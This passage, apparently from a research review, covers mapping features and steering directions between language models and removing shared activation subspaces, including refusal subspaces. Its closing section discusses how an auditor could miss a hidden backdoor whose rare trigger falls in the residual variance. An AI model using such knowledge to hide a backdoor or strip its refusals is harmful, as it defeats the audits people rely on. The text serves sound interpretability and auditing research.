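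A search for the most similar feature in the second model always finds one, even if that model doesn't represent the labeled concept. One should therefore test a borrowed label like any other, by using it to predict the feature's activations on new texts, and compare its accuracy with that of a randomly chosen label. SharedSAE's descriptions, which agreed across models for selected latents, need the same check. Puri and colleagues found that steering along a single matched direction often produced incoherent text, so they combined several related directions.

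### A usable map and a common mechanism

A successful transfer shows that a map connects the two models' activations well enough for some purpose, but the models may have computed those activations in different ways. Suppose one model adds 27 and 48 digit by digit, while another has memorised the answer. If both represent 75 before writing it, a linear map can connect the two representations, and steering towards "75" will work in both models.

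The best of the 20 linear maps by Gabriel and colleagues connected Mamba with SmolLM2 and found the matching text in 97 per cent of cases, even though the two models must move information between tokens in different ways because Mamba has no attention.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Ventriloquist LLMs*, generated text by combining two models. They mapped one model's final activations into the other's space, then used the second model's output head, which turns activations into tokens, to produce the text. On 100 multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 7B scored 70 per cent through the head of Llama 3 8B, the same as on its own. In the other direction, Llama scored 58 per cent, also the same as on its own, though another run gave 68 and 48 per cent. Accuracy thus depended mainly on the model that processed the question.

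The quality of the text depended strongly on how often the two models split it into the same tokens, with a correlation of 0.90 across 23 model pairs. Source models with fewer than 4 billion parameters gave poor results regardless of the tokenizer. Gorbett and Jana conclude that the models have compatible output spaces, but that this is not evidence of shared reasoning.

They also found that maps between layers at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth gave no correct answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test apparently sends the mapped activations straight to the output head and skips the remaining layers. Even the second model's own middle activations might fail the same test. Sadeghi and Becker's maps worked at 44 per cent of the depth, and in their test the remaining layers still processed the result.

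Murphy and Brostow provide the best evidence that models share more than an output vocabulary. They rotated their word directions from one model to another and also compared how different models arrange them. The similarity rose from 0.50 in the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.64 for the vectors in the output heads alone. The layers just before the output therefore seem to respond to changes in similar ways. But each direction summarises the average effect of all the remaining layers, which could be the same for two different sequences of steps.

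### Removing a shared subspace

One way to test whether a model uses a subspace is to remove it and measure what changes. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DECODESHARE*, did this for directions that one model uses in many tasks. They collected activations while the model generated text, computed principal components over all the tasks, and kept those that accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the retained variance in every task. They then removed these directions during generation only. As a control, they removed an equal number of other directions that held a similar share of the activations' squared length.

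In Llama 2 7B, removing a 32-dimensional shared subspace lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 44.1 to 28.5 per cent, while the matched controls had little effect. But removing only three particular dimensions of that subspace left accuracy at 44.9 per cent, and removing the other 29 lowered it to 27.3 per cent. A direction can therefore be active in every task without these tasks depending on it, although it may still matter for something else.

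The token positions at which activations are measured also matter. In a comparison on seven tasks, removing 48 directions estimated during generation reduced average accuracy by 19.5 percentage points, while removing directions estimated from the last token of the prompt had no effect. The JIVE protocol suggested earlier averages activations over a whole text, so its loadings may not suit interventions during generation. One should estimate them again at the positions where the intervention takes place.

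Shao and colleagues also put the removed part back. For Llama 2 at layer 10, this restored all 449 answers that the removal had changed, while putting back activations outside the subspace restored none. Both results follow by construction, because the first undoes the removal and the second replaces something the removal never touched. Inserting the shared part from a different question was more informative, and it restored answers about as often as inserting the original. Much of what the removal destroyed may therefore be a constant that the model needs to work normally, rather than information about the question. The method also removes the average activation along these directions, which would explain why the shared part from another question works.

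Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026), in *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, studied side effects within individual models. They estimated a two-dimensional subspace for each of five kinds of request that models refuse, such as requests for pirated or sexual content. They then removed one subspace at a time and measured how the log-probability of "refuse" changed relative to that of "comply". In Llama 3 8B, this margin moved by an average of 4.06 for the kind of request whose subspace was removed and 3.71 for the other kinds. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected harmful and sexual requests, but removing the subspace for either of those had little effect on deceptive ones.

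The overlap between two subspaces did not reliably predict these effects. One reason may be that Sharma and colleagues excluded the general "refuse or comply" directions when they measured overlap but left them in the subspaces they removed, so those directions could have caused most of the side effects. The random subspaces in their control had 147 to 319 times less effect, but they matched the removed subspaces only in dimension. Two random dimensions out of 4,096 hold about 0.05 per cent of the variation on average, so this control is much easier to beat than the one in DecodeShare.

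### The same test for factors shared between models

Both studies look for directions shared across tasks or behaviours within one model, where the coordinates stay the same. Finding directions shared across models requires a different experiment, because each model has its own loadings.

It seems better to replace the joint scores than to delete the joint directions, which could damage the individual part as well. If h is a model's activation on one text, z its joint scores and z′ the joint scores of another text, the new activation is

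h′ = h + U_k(z′ − z).

This changes only the joint scores and keeps the average activation. If the joint pattern is language and the second text is French, a model that uses the pattern should start to reply in French. One would run this test in every model, using that model's own loadings. If only one model switches to French, the models share the pattern, but only that model uses it to set the language of its reply.

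Each model also needs its own controls. Swapping the scores of an individual pattern with the same variance as the one being tested would show whether any change of that size has the same effect. The strength of each intervention should be set as Sadeghi and Becker did, so that all the interventions disturb neutral text equally. If an intervention has no effect, the model may still encode the same information along other directions, so a failed test is weaker evidence than a successful one.

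### Two shortcuts in an audit

Suppose an auditor compares a new model with three older ones to find out whether the new model behaves in unusual ways. The auditor could make serious mistakes by assuming, to save time, that joint factors are real features or that individual factors are noise.

An auditor who assumes that every shared factor is a real feature would waste effort on patterns such as text length, which every model contains for trivial reasons. A greater danger is that the auditor could miss a hidden behaviour. If all four models learned from the outputs of the same older model, they may have inherited the same hidden behaviour, which would then appear in the joint part, where the auditor expects only ordinary features of language. The assumption also encourages people to reuse probes without testing them, although the transferred probe for giving in to the user ranked only 62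 per cent of pairs correctly.

An auditor who dismissed individual factors as noise would discard what they are looking for. Suppose the new model has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one in 10,000 texts and shifts the activation on those texts about as far as a typical text lies from the average. The backdoor then accounts for about 0.01 per cent of the variation. In the earlier example, where the variance of the i-th of 2,048 components is proportional to 1/i, that is about as much as component 1,200, while component 50 accounts for 0.24 per cent. If the auditor kept only 50 components, the backdoor would fall in the residual, and they would miss it even if they studied every individual pattern. With 5,000 texts, there is also a 61 per cent chance that the trigger never appears.

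For finding a backdoor, the choice of texts matters more than the method. If the trigger appeared in 5 per cent of the texts, the backdoor would be one of the model's three or four strongest patterns. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can still include chat templates, tool outputs, unusual formats and requests on sensitive topics, and should look at the residual as well as the individual part.

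The opposite mistake is to treat every individual factor as a discovery. This also wastes time, because many factors may be as uninformative as most of the exclusive crosscoder latents and the least universal vision dimensions described earlier. An auditor with limited time could first change each factor's scores automatically and measure the effect on the outputs, then try to interpret the factors with the largest effects, whether joint or individual.
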